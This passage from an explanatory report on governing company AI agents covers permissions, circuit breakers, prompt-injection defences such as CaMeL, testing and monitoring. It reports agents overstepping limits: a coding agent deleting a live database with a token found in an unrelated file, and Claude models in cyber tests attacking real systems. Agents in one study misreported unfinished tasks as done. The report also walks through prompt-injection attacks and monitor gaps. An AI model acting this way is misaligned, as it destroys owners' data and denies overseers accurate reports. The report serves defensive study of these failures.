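sub-agent's access = parent's access ∩ access the subtask needs

The symbol ∩ means that the sub-agent gets only what appears in both sets. If the parent can read and edit all contracts and the subtask is to summarise one, the sub-agent can read that contract. If the subtask needs salary data that the parent can't see, the sub-agent can't see it either. Without this rule, an agent could get around its own limits by starting one with more permissions.

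The rule doesn't protect an agent that has its own access and receives a request from another agent. Suppose a sales agent without access to salaries asks the human resources agent for a project team's salaries so that it can prepare a cost estimate. The human resources agent can read them, treats the request as legitimate and sends the figures. This is the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority induces an agent to use its own authority for them. Reid and colleagues note that language models are particularly susceptible because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority behind an instruction.

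To prevent this, the salary system has to check the permissions of both the human resources agent and the person the sales agent is working for before it releases the data. That person's identity has to accompany the request in a form the agents can't change, such as a digitally signed token. A sentence claiming that the finance director approved the request is not enough. In the Hugging Face intrusion, an agent continued an attack after accepting this kind of go-ahead from another agent.

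Reid and colleagues recommend checking permissions again at every sensitive action, because they can change during a long task. If an employee moves to another department at noon, an agent that started work for them at nine should immediately lose access to the old department's files.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent (Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6) deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The company's founder described the incident about 30 hours later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). No other agent was involved, so the failure came from the agent's permissions, not from coordination between agents.

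The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a login credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. The agent sent the command, Railway's system required no confirmation, and nine seconds later the live database was gone, apparently along with its backups.

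PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and rebuilt recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Meanwhile, customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Railway recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

More written rules would probably not have helped. PocketOS had already told the agent not to run destructive commands unless someone asked for them, and the agent quoted such a rule when Crane asked what had happened. Its explanation of why it broke the rule is weak evidence of the real cause, since a model can give a plausible but wrong explanation of its behaviour.

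The two companies disagree about the token. Crane says that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to the staging environment would have stopped the deletion. However, PocketOS needed the token to manage its services' domains, probably including the live ones. Abdelwahab describes limits on where a token works but mentions none on what it can do there, so a token for the live environment might still have deleted the live database. The surest control would have been a token that could only change domains.

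Railway responded by making deletion reversible. It already waited 48 hours before erasing a volume deleted through its website, but the route the agent used erased volumes immediately. Railway has now added the same delay to that route. Crane noticed the problem within minutes, so he could have cancelled the deletion if the delay had been in place.

### Separating proposals from actions

A company can also stop agents from acting directly on important systems. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a design in which the agent submits a structured request with a reason. A separate program checks whether company policy allows the action, given the real state of the system, and whether the action fits the stated reason. It carries out the action only if both checks pass. Under this design, the PocketOS agent would have had to request the deletion of a particular volume and give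 the problem in staging as its reason. The program could have detected that the volume belonged to the live service and rejected the request.

In a test on cloud infrastructure, the policy check blocked 93% of unsafe requests and the second check blocked the rest, with a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds. The design depends on good rules and on every change going through the program. An agent that finds a powerful token in a file can bypass the program, so the design doesn't replace least privilege.

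The same separation works in everyday jobs. OpenAI suggests letting a coding agent propose a fix but not merge it into the main code. A finance agent could likewise prepare a payment but need a person, or a program with its own evidence, to release it. A second agent adds little protection if it relies on the same forged invoice as the first.

### Spending limits and circuit breakers

A circuit breaker automatically halts agents when a count, rate, cost or loss passes a set limit. It is useful when each action looks acceptable and the danger comes from repetition. For example, some of Anthropic's agents each sent 30 requests a second to a shared queue. A limit on requests would have stopped them without anyone having to judge their reasoning.

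The breaker has to count across the whole team. If ten agents each have their own limit of 40 refunds a night, together they can issue 400. Actions already in progress matter too. Let T be the threshold, k the number of payments that can be in progress at once and c the largest payment. If the breaker counts only completed payments, then

total paid < T + k × c

A breaker set at $8,000 could let almost $10,000 through if ten agents each had a $200 refund in progress when it tripped. The company can keep the total to $8,000 by having the software reserve each amount before paying it.

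The breaker should both stop a task and cancel its access tokens. OpenAI points out that stopping a task may leave its tokens valid, while cancelling a token may not stop work that has already begun. Reid and colleagues add that stopping an orchestrator must also stop the sub-agents it started, which could otherwise continue unseen. They recommend limiting how long each agent can run and how many can exist at once, in case the shutdown signal fails. Agents should not be able to reset the breaker themselves.

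If a threshold is too low, the breaker will stop legitimate work, for instance when a product recall leads to hundreds of genuine refunds. The company can set the threshold above the level reached on its busiest normal day and check that the worst loss possible at that threshold is acceptable. If no threshold meets both conditions, the company needs a smaller limit on each refund or a delay before payment.

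### The Rule of Two

Agents that read outside material face another danger, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or web page. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits the damage by restricting combinations of abilities. Without supervision, an agent should have no more than two of these three in one session:

- It processes material that an attacker could have written.
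- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An email assistant that can read messages from anyone, access private mail, and send emails without approval could obey a hidden instruction in a spam message to collect private emails and send them to the attacker. The company could remove any one of these abilities by letting the assistant read messages only from trusted senders, giving it no access to private mail, or requiring a person to approve what it sends. An agent's abilities can also change during a session. For example, it could research on the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

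A team of agents can break the rule even if no single agent does. Suppose one agent reads the web, another reads customer records and a third sends emails. Each has only one of these abilities, but if they pass text to one another, an instruction on a web page can reach the second agent, and the third can send the records out. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking how permissions combine across a company's agents at the design stage. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that sub-agents inherit a record of the abilities already used in the session, so that starting a new agent doesn't reset the count.

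Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes, and the PocketOS agent could have deleted the database without reading any text from an attacker.

### CaMeL, and what happens when agents talk

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, protects an agent by separating its decisions from the outside material it reads. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the design uses two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request but none of the outside material, and writes a program that lists the steps. The quarantined model reads the outside material but can't use tools. The software that runs the program also labels each piece of data with its origin, so it can block actions such as sending private data to a stranger.

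Suppose a user asks for a summary of meeting notes to be sent to Julie, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in the notes to send them to Ruth as well. The program has one sending step, with Julie as the recipient. The hidden instruction might distort the summary, but it can't add a second recipient.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection attacks, with provable security, while an undefended agent solved 84%. The proof covers which actions the agent can take and where data can go under the company's rules, but it doesn't guarantee that a summary of a misleading document is true.

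The guarantee also doesn't automatically carry over to a team of agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, an orchestrator summarised the result, and a third sent the summary over Slack. The researchers hid an instruction in the database. The first two agents treated it as untrusted data, but the orchestrator then included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. As a result, the third agent's privileged model read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

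The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, is a strict form of structured handoff. Each message between agents has separate parts for trusted instructions and data. The software rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool's output, and the receiving agent's privileged model never receives the data part. The orchestrator can tell the third agent to send the attached content to the attached recipient, but it can't put the content into the instruction.

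Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a version of AgentDojo for teams. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two results differ by only about nine attacks out of 4,745, so the argument for multi-CaMeL depends more on its design and the Slack demonstration than on this difference.

The protection reduces task success by more than the original gap between 77% and 84%. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL in each agent lowered success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 points and a further 0.85. GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack without CaMeL, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt their methods might still succeed. A company using a strong model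 would therefore see its success rate fall by about 14 points in return for protection that this test couldn't show to be useful. That may be worthwhile for agents that read strangers' emails and can move money, but it is hard to justify for agents that only summarise internal documents.

### Do tight limits defeat the purpose?

Companies buy agents partly because they can handle situations nobody planned for, and tight limits can remove that advantage. Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never get beyond experiments because risk assessors won't approve behaviour they can't predict. The usual solution is to restrict the system until it fits an ordinary risk assessment, which leaves mainly narrow, procedural tasks. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can also push employees towards less supervised tools.

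Asking a person to approve every extra permission is a poor compromise. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor whose users approved 93% of their coding agent's requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but people who nearly always click yes are unlikely to examine each request carefully.

A company can better answer the objection by loosening limits for a particular task and tightening them afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this approach, with explicit authorisation whenever an agent needs more access. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested the approach on tasks from an invented company with six departments. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of unnecessary exposure, weighted by risk. Adding a small model that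 read each task and predicted the permissions it needed raised the reduction to 84.4%.

But the small model also withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks, more than twice the limit Noyan had set for real use. The 84.4% figure also somewhat overstates the benefit, because it counts those wrongly withheld permissions as reduced exposure. Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld necessary permissions in only 11% of tasks but granted more unnecessary ones. Automatic scoping is therefore promising, but agents still need a quick way to request missing permissions.

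Parkinson and colleagues propose such a way, which they call elastic least privilege. An agent starts with little access and can borrow more for a limited time, within boundaries set by its owner. Each loan uses up part of a budget, and more powerful permissions cost more. The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, through the multiplier

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the forbidden combination already present. Under the Rule of Two, an agent with one of the three abilities pays 1.5 times the basic price, and an agent with two pays 3 times. The software refuses the third ability at any price. If the agent keeps borrowing the same permission for legitimate work, its owner can make it permanent.

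A coding assistant could thus read one repository by default and get permission to change it for half an hour when someone asks it to fix a fault. Nobody has yet shown that this works in practice, and agents may not use the prices sensibly. A company can try a simpler version now by recording all its agents' blocked requests and having someone review them each week. If an agent repeatedly needs the same permission for legitimate work, the company can grant it, as long as the worst possible loss is still acceptable.

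## How can a company test a system of agents before relying on it?

A company can test a system of agents by running the whole system many times on tasks with known correct outcomes, breaking parts of the system on purpose, and then giving it small amounts of real work. Testing each agent alone is still useful, but it can't show how agents respond to each other's mistakes or behave when they share a resource. Even many successful runs can't rule out a rare failure, so the company still needs limits on payments and access after testing.

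### What to measure

Suppose an insurer wants three agents to handle small claims for damage to homes. An intake agent reads the claim form, photos and repair quote. An assessment agent compares them with the policy and proposes an amount, and a payment agent prepares the transfer and writes to the customer. Each might pass its own tests. But if the intake agent misreads a $1,050 quote as $10,500, the outcome depends on whether the assessment agent questions the figure. A test that gave the assessment agent only correct quotes would not show whether it does.

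A test of the whole system should measure:

- **Success over repeated runs.** Agents can respond differently to the same input. If the system settles a particular claim correctly 90% of the time, it will get eight runs out of eight right only 43% of the time.
- **Behaviour when one agent fails or gives false information.** Testers can replace the intake agent with a script that stops responding or reports wrong amounts, and see whether the error reaches the payment.
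- **Load on shared resources.** The insurer can raise the number of claims to the level it would expect after a storm and watch for queues and repeated requests.
- **Cost per correctly settled claim**, including staff time.
- **Recovery.** Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, suggest timing how long a manager takes to trace a bad result back to the one wrong figure that caused it.

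### Increasing the exposure in stages

That report, an earlier one from the Gradient Institute, recommends four stages, each of which exposes the company to more possible harm: simple simulations, a sandbox (an isolated copy of the real working environment), a limited pilot, and full use with monitoring. Along the way, the company compares the system with baselines and carries out red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system fail. Reid and colleagues leave it to each company to decide what level of risk is acceptable. If the insurer's staff currently pay the wrong amount on 4% of small claims, its conditions might look like this:

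| Stage | What the insurer does | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Runs 300 closed claims, rechecked by experts, with simulated policy and payment systems | At most 4 wrong payments (1.3%) |
| Baseline | Gives the same claims to a single agent, and compares both with staff | The team has the lowest cost per correctly settled claim |
| Red teaming in a sandbox | Adds false amounts, forged quotes, outages and a surge of claims | No payment exceeds the policy limit, and staff trace each planted error within 15 minutes |
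| Pilot | Handles 300 real claims under $1,000, with staff approving each payment | At most 4% of the agents' proposals are wrong, and none seriously |
| Gradual release | Handles 10% of claims, then half, then all | The error rate stays below 4% for a month at each step |

In the simulation, only the surroundings should be artificial. The agents need the same models, instructions, tools and controls that they will have in real use. They also need to work together for many steps, so that they build up realistic histories.

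Simulations are usually simpler than real work, so Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. A factor of 3 raises the 1.3% in the table to 4%, the same as the staff's rate. The factor is a judgement, but the pilot can improve it. If the agents make errors on 1% of simulated claims and 2.5% of pilot claims, the insurer can use a factor of 2.5 for similar tests in future. A system with a true error rate of 3% could also, by chance, make only four errors in 300 claims. Passing the simulation is therefore a good enough reason to start the sandbox tests, but it doesn't reliably predict how the system will perform with customers.

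For red teaming, Reid and colleagues suggest giving agents contradictory goals, withholding important information from one of them, or making a tool work only some of the time. The insurer could also plant the $10,500 quote and measure what one misplaced digit costs in overpayment and in staff time to correct it. The testers should be independent of the developers or rewarded for finding faults, because developers usually have a deadline to meet.

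A pilot can make a system look better than it is. Reid and colleagues warn that close supervision may hide coordination problems that appear when people supervise less. The pilot in the table therefore counts errors in the agents' proposals before staff correct them. The insurer could also run the last part of the pilot with only the supervision it plans to keep.

### Two weeks of attacks on six agents

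Open-ended attacks can find failures nobody thought to include in a test plan. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 using and attacking six agents.

The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an email account and its own virtual machine, on which it could run any command. The agents also used the chat service Discord to communicate with people and, in some cases, with each other. Their memory was a set of text files with long-term notes and daily logs. They could edit these files, including those containing their own instructions.

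Shapira and colleagues present eleven main case studies. In these, agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and used computing resources without limit. Some accepted a false identity or passed unsafe practices on to other agents. Attackers also partly took over a system.

In one case, a researcher asked an agent she didn't own to keep a password secret, and later to delete an email about it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After she twice approved what it called the "nuclear" option, it reset its email program and lost access to its own mail. It didn't reliably check that the secret was gone. In several other cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they hadn't. The insurer's testers should therefore check the payment records themselves, even if the payment agent reports paying the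 right amount.

Some problems arose without an attacker. An agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept replying to messages it had already answered, because Shapira and colleagues hadn't specified when to stop. They took several days to refine this instruction.

The study shows that these failures can happen but not how often, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples, not estimating failure rates. Some attacks failed, including an attempt to get an agent to help with forged emails. The agents had unusually broad access, and the researchers didn't follow OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people message an agent directly. People started most of the agents' actions, partly because scheduled tasks often failed at first. A company can try the attacks from the eleven cases on its own system, but it needs other tests to estimate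 how often its agents will fail.

### How many clean runs are enough?

If a serious failure has probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, the company needs enough clean runs to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last column of the table assumes that the insurer handles 2,000 claims a month.

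| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 100 a month |
| 1% | 299 | 20 a month |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2 a month |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1 every five months |

300 pilot claims without a serious failure put the rate below about 1%, which could still mean almost 20 serious failures a month. If one run fails, the insurer needs 473 runs in total, with no other failure, to reach the same 1% limit. The insurer should choose the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes them less reliable.

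The runs also have to be independent and similar to real work. Suppose the insurer runs 60 claims five times each. If the result depends mainly on the claim, the 300 runs provide little more evidence than 60 would, and the upper limit on the failure rate is closer to 5% than to 1%. If the program or person checking the runs misses half of all serious failures, even 300 independent and apparently clean runs show only that the rate is below about 2%. Reid and colleagues therefore advise companies that use a language model as a judge to compare its verdicts with human ones, and to repeat this whenever the system changes meaningfully.

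At $2 a run, ruling out a failure rate of 0.01% would cost about $60,000, and the insurer would have to pay again after a major change. Reid and colleagues consider red teaming better suited to finding rare failures than repeated testing under normal conditions. However, red teaming can't measure the failure rate, because the testers choose unusually difficult conditions. If a single failure could be disastrous, the insurer also needs a fixed limit, such as a cap in the payment system.

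### Keeping the test away from real systems

A test can cause harm if the agents can reach real systems. In July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. They were told they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the test environment (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

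In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The agent then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Each agent was working alone, so a company needs a secure test environment even before it connects its agents to each other.

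In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, which seemed to believe that everything they found was simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded in September that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had acted recklessly. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a system card (a report published with a new model) that month, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, because recent incidents had made it less certain.

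Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it asks outside testers of models with reduced safeguards to take several precautions:

- Check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed.
- Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision.
- Confirm that the task can be solved, since agents often look for other routes when it can't.
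- State limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no access may be wrong.
- Monitor each run live, and end it if the agent goes beyond its permitted scope.

These models were running without their usual safeguards and had been told to attack something, so Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The insurer is more likely to have a simpler accident. A payment agent under test might have a live password and pay a real person, or email hundreds of customers about invented claims. To prevent this, the insurer can use fictional customers, passwords that work only in the sandbox and a network that blocks outside connections. Before each test, it can send a harmless request to an outside address and check that it fails.

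Agents may behave differently in an isolated test if they think nothing in it is real. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. A sandbox test can't show whether agents would act the same way in real use, which is another reason to follow it with a small, supervised pilot.

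### When to test again

Reid and colleagues argue that rewording an agent's instructions or adding a tool effectively makes it a different agent for testing purposes. After an update, the company needs to retest both the agent and the team, because the other agents' ways of working with it may no longer be suitable. For example, a more cautious assessment model might request extra documents for every claim. It could score higher when tested alone, yet cause claims to pile up at the intake agent.

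Changing the model can greatly change how a system behaves. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they were authorised to attack. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. In Anthropic's recreation of its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models were safer in both tests, but with differences this large, 300 clean runs with one model are little evidence of how its replacement will behave.

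The insurer can keep its test claims and planted errors and rerun them whenever a model or tool changes. It should also use a fixed version of each model where the vendor offers one, so that the model doesn't change without a test. Reid and colleagues also suggest testing several wordings of the instructions that have the same meaning. If the results hardly differ, a shorter test may be enough after a minor edit to the instructions.

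### What developers' own tests leave out

A vendor's safety score is a poor substitute for these tests. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 benchmarks and ran twelve models on four of them. The four rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), with a p-value of 0.94, so the researchers found no evidence that the rankings agreed. Some disagreement is expected because the benchmarks covered different risks. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests may still obey an instruction hidden in a document. But a buyer can't identify the safest model for its purposes from one benchmark.

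Developers publish few evaluations of agents working together, and those in system cards tend to measure capability. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 lists multi-agent orchestration among its capability tests. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 with one agent and 93.3 with several, according to Anthropic's card as reported by R&D World (2026). The team found more answers, but the scores don't measure how it would respond if one member reported a false one. The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 covers agentic safety and prompt injection, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Such results can help the insurer choose a model for each agent, but it still has to find out how its own three agents affect one another. It could do this by running small versions of Anthropic's August experiments with lying scouts and overloaded queues, using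 false repair quotes and a surge of storm claims.

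## How can a company see what its agents are doing?

A company can follow its agents' work by listing the agents and their owners, and by recording every message and action for a task in one linked trace. Software can then search the traces for known dangers and unusual activity, and a language model can read any traces that need a closer look. The company has to monitor the agents as a group, because some problems look normal in each agent's own record. When a task fails, language models can often name the responsible agent, but they are wrong often enough that someone should check their answer before acting on it.

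### A list of agents and their owners

The list should give each agent's job, the model it runs on, the systems it can read or change, and the name of the employee accountable for its configuration and behaviour. Reid and colleagues recommend that every running copy have its own identity. If an insurer runs three copies of its claims agent and the log records only "claims agent", nobody can tell which copy approved a bad claim.

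Even when a company knows which agent caused a problem, it may not know whom the agent was acting for. Several people's agents may share one login, or one agent may serve many employees without recording who made each request. Reid and colleagues advise companies to add agents to the system that manages employees' access, and not to let agents use their users' passwords. When an orchestrator starts a sub-agent, it can automatically add the sub-agent to the company's list of agents and record itself as the parent. The company can also compare the list with its login records every month to find unregistered agents.

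### One trace for the whole task

Each agent has its own history, so when three agents work on a task, the evidence is split across three histories. A trace combines this evidence by attaching the same task identifier to every message, tool call and delegated subtask. Each entry also includes a reference to the entry that led to it, so a person can work backwards from a wrong result.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful list of what to record. For the whole task, its traces contain the original instruction, the system's design, and each agent's prompts and tools. For each step, they contain the agent's name, everything it received, what it wrote, and the inputs and results of any tool calls. A small program between the agents and the language model copies all this, so developers don't have to change the agents.

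Reid and colleagues suggest also recording what the receiving agent understood. The invented trace below shows why. The insurer's three agents are handling a claim for a damaged kitchen ceiling. The repair costs $2,400 and the customer pays the first $500 (the excess), so the insurer owes $1,900.

| Step | Follows | Agent | What it received | What it understood | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
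| 1 | – | Intake | Claim form, repair quote for $2,400, excess of $500 | The insurer owes $1,900 | Sent "$1,900 after excess" to assessment |
| 2 | 1 | Assessment | "$1,900 after excess" | The repair costs $1,900 | Looked up the policy |
| 3 | 2 | Assessment | "Excess $500, limit $20,000" | It still has to subtract $500 | Sent "Approve $1,400" to payment |
| 4 | 3 | Payment | "Approve $1,400" | The customer should get $1,400 | Prepared a transfer of $1,400 |

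The customer gets $500 too little. The payment agent followed its instruction, and the subtraction at step 3 would have been right if the repair had cost $1,900. The error began at step 2, where the assessment agent received an amount with the excess already removed and treated it as the full cost.

Without the column for what each agent understood, the trace would show $1,900, a $500 excess and a $1,400 payment, which looks like an ordinary deduction. The column also suggests a fix, which is to give the handoff separate fields for the repair cost and the excess.

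*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a real error of this kind. A program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of US presidents farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair ended up in the final answer.

Recording what agents understood uses extra tokens, and an agent may describe its own understanding wrongly. The insurer can limit both problems by having agents record this only at handoffs and in named fields. If the assessment agent had to enter the repair cost, a program could compare the agent's $1,900 with the $2,400 on the quote.

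### Rules, alarms and models that read traces

Fixed rules catch dangers the company can describe in advance. The insurer could flag any payment above the policy limit, any agent that isn't on the list, and any sub-agent still running after its orchestrator has stopped. Rules cost little to run and give the same result every time. But they would probably miss the ceiling claim, because $1,400 is a plausible payment.

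Statistical alarms compare activity with its usual level. If claims normally take m messages on average, with a standard deviation of s, the insurer can calculate

z = (x − m) / s

for a claim that took x messages, and raise an alarm when z is above 3. With an average of 40 messages and a standard deviation of 10, the alarm would go off above 70. If the counts followed a normal distribution, about three ordinary claims out of 2,000 would set it off each month. Real counts often include a few very complicated claims, which would cause more false alarms. The insurer could instead set the alarm at the level that only 0.5% of past claims exceeded, and expect about ten alarms a month. The same method works for costs and for the rate of requests to a shared system.

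A model that reads traces can find problems nobody wrote a rule for, such as an agent that approved a claim because of an instruction in the customer's letter. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers for monitoring its own agents. Probes examine a model's internal activity, a second model reviews what the agent did, another agent investigates, and a further automated investigation follows before people respond. Most companies rent their models and can't examine the models' internal activity, so they would have to start with the reviewing model.

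Even a developer with full access can leave gaps in its monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a review published in October by the evaluation group METR, found gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not checked the fixes, according to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also now monitors all runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Other companies can look for gaps by measuring what share of their agents' actions reaches a monitor.

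### What monitoring each agent separately misses

**Harmful work split into harmless parts.** In the supplier fraud described earlier, a monitor that read each of the three agents' records separately would see only routine jobs. Anderson cites research by Makins and colleagues showing that this kind of monitoring fails when an attacker divides up the work, and knows of no current method that works differently.

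A shared task identifier links the parts of an attack only if they belong to one task, and an attacker could send them as three separate requests. The company should also group actions by what they affect. If a program collected everything that happened to one bank account in the past week, a reviewer would see that the account was new, its only invoice arrived the same day, and all the documents came from one email address.

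**Loops.** Suppose the assessment agent asks the intake agent for a clearer photo. The intake agent has only one photo and sends it again, so the assessment agent repeats its request. Each message is reasonable, and one request every ten minutes is too few to set off an alarm for high message rates. But the trace shows the same request going to the same agent repeatedly, without any new information. A program can count these repeats and alert someone after the third.

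Reid and colleagues describe how agents can slowly drift from their goal as they keep adapting to one another, until their shared terms no longer match the facts or what people asked for. There may be no first error to find. For example, an insurer tells its agents to treat a claim as urgent if the customer can't live at home. The intake agent starts to include customers without a working kitchen, the assessment agent accepts this, and both later add customers with a broken oven.

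Statistical alarms can miss drift if the company keeps updating what it considers normal. If urgent claims rise by 5% a month and the insurer recalculates its average every month, no month looks unusual, but the number doubles in just over 14 months. The insurer should also compare current figures with those from its original tests, and have someone check a few finished claims against the original instruction.

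Some evidence of drift appears only in shared files. Reid and colleagues think that monitoring such files in AI Village could have flagged the empty file behind the invented mailing list, which took up more than eight hours of each agent's time.

They also recommend a map of how information moves between agents. If the map includes files and other shared systems as well as messages, it can reveal links nobody planned. OpenAI's agents coordinated the Hugging Face intrusion through an internal service that wasn't meant for messages, and such a map would have shown hundreds of agents connected to that service.

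### Can software find the agent at fault?

Reading a long trace by hand is slow, so researchers are testing whether models can find the cause of a failure, a task called automatic failure attribution. They measure agent accuracy, which is how often the model names the responsible agent, and step accuracy, which is how often it names the exact step where the failure began. A model can name the right agent but the wrong step, because one agent may act many times (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026).

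According to *FALAT* (2026), research on this problem began with Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. People had marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. Models at the time identified the right agent in roughly half of the cases and the right step in about one in eight.

Who&When included what the agents wrote but not everything they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of its cases, even a developer couldn't reliably find the cause of the failure from this record. They collected 220 new failures with complete traces, then hid parts of the traces to see how much the missing information mattered.

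A larger dataset, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. *DeFA* (2026) tested three newer models (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max) on text runs from this dataset. The figures in the last row come from only prompting the models to go through each trace step by step. *DeFA*'s own method, which follows how information passed between steps, did better with all three.

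| Failed runs and information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, agents' outputs only | 51–54% | 12.5–13.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete traces and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro, newer models | 66–75% | 66–72% |

The comparison within Chen and colleagues' study is the most useful for a company because it used the same failures each time. Complete traces nearly doubled step accuracy, so better records can help even if the company keeps the same model. Rerunning the task from a suspect step, with a correction, added only three points. In these tests, the model had the right answer to the task. Without it, step accuracy with complete traces fell to 26.1%.

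The much higher figures for Who&When Pro are harder to interpret because the models are newer and the errors, which researchers inserted, may be easier to notice than ones agents make naturally. A company should therefore expect lower accuracy on its own failures until it has tested some. An inexact answer can still save time. In *DeFA*'s tests, the models named a step within three of the right one about 87% of the time, so a person could usually start with the named step and the three on either side instead of the whole trace.

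Errors near the start are especially hard to find. In Magentic-One, a system with a central orchestrator, most failures began early, often with a poor plan or a task given to the wrong agent. Chen and colleagues report that step accuracy on this system was 8% for errors in the first third of the run and 52% for errors in the last third. A bad plan can look sensible until later steps fail, so a reviewer should read the original plan even if the model identifies a later step as the error.

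Guo and colleagues built BLADE, which looks for errors in how agents use information. It first estimates which earlier steps each step relied on. It then checks whether the agent used that information correctly, repeated an existing error or repaired one. Finally, a model reads the whole trace with these findings and chooses the step it judges to have caused the failure. On 1,228 failed runs, BLADE's accuracy in identifying the correct step was 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points higher than when the same model judged the whole trace at once.

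Checking more handoffs didn't always help. On three groups of runs, BLADE did at least as well when it checked only 13% to 23% as many handoffs as in a full check, perhaps because checking weakly related steps produced misleading findings.

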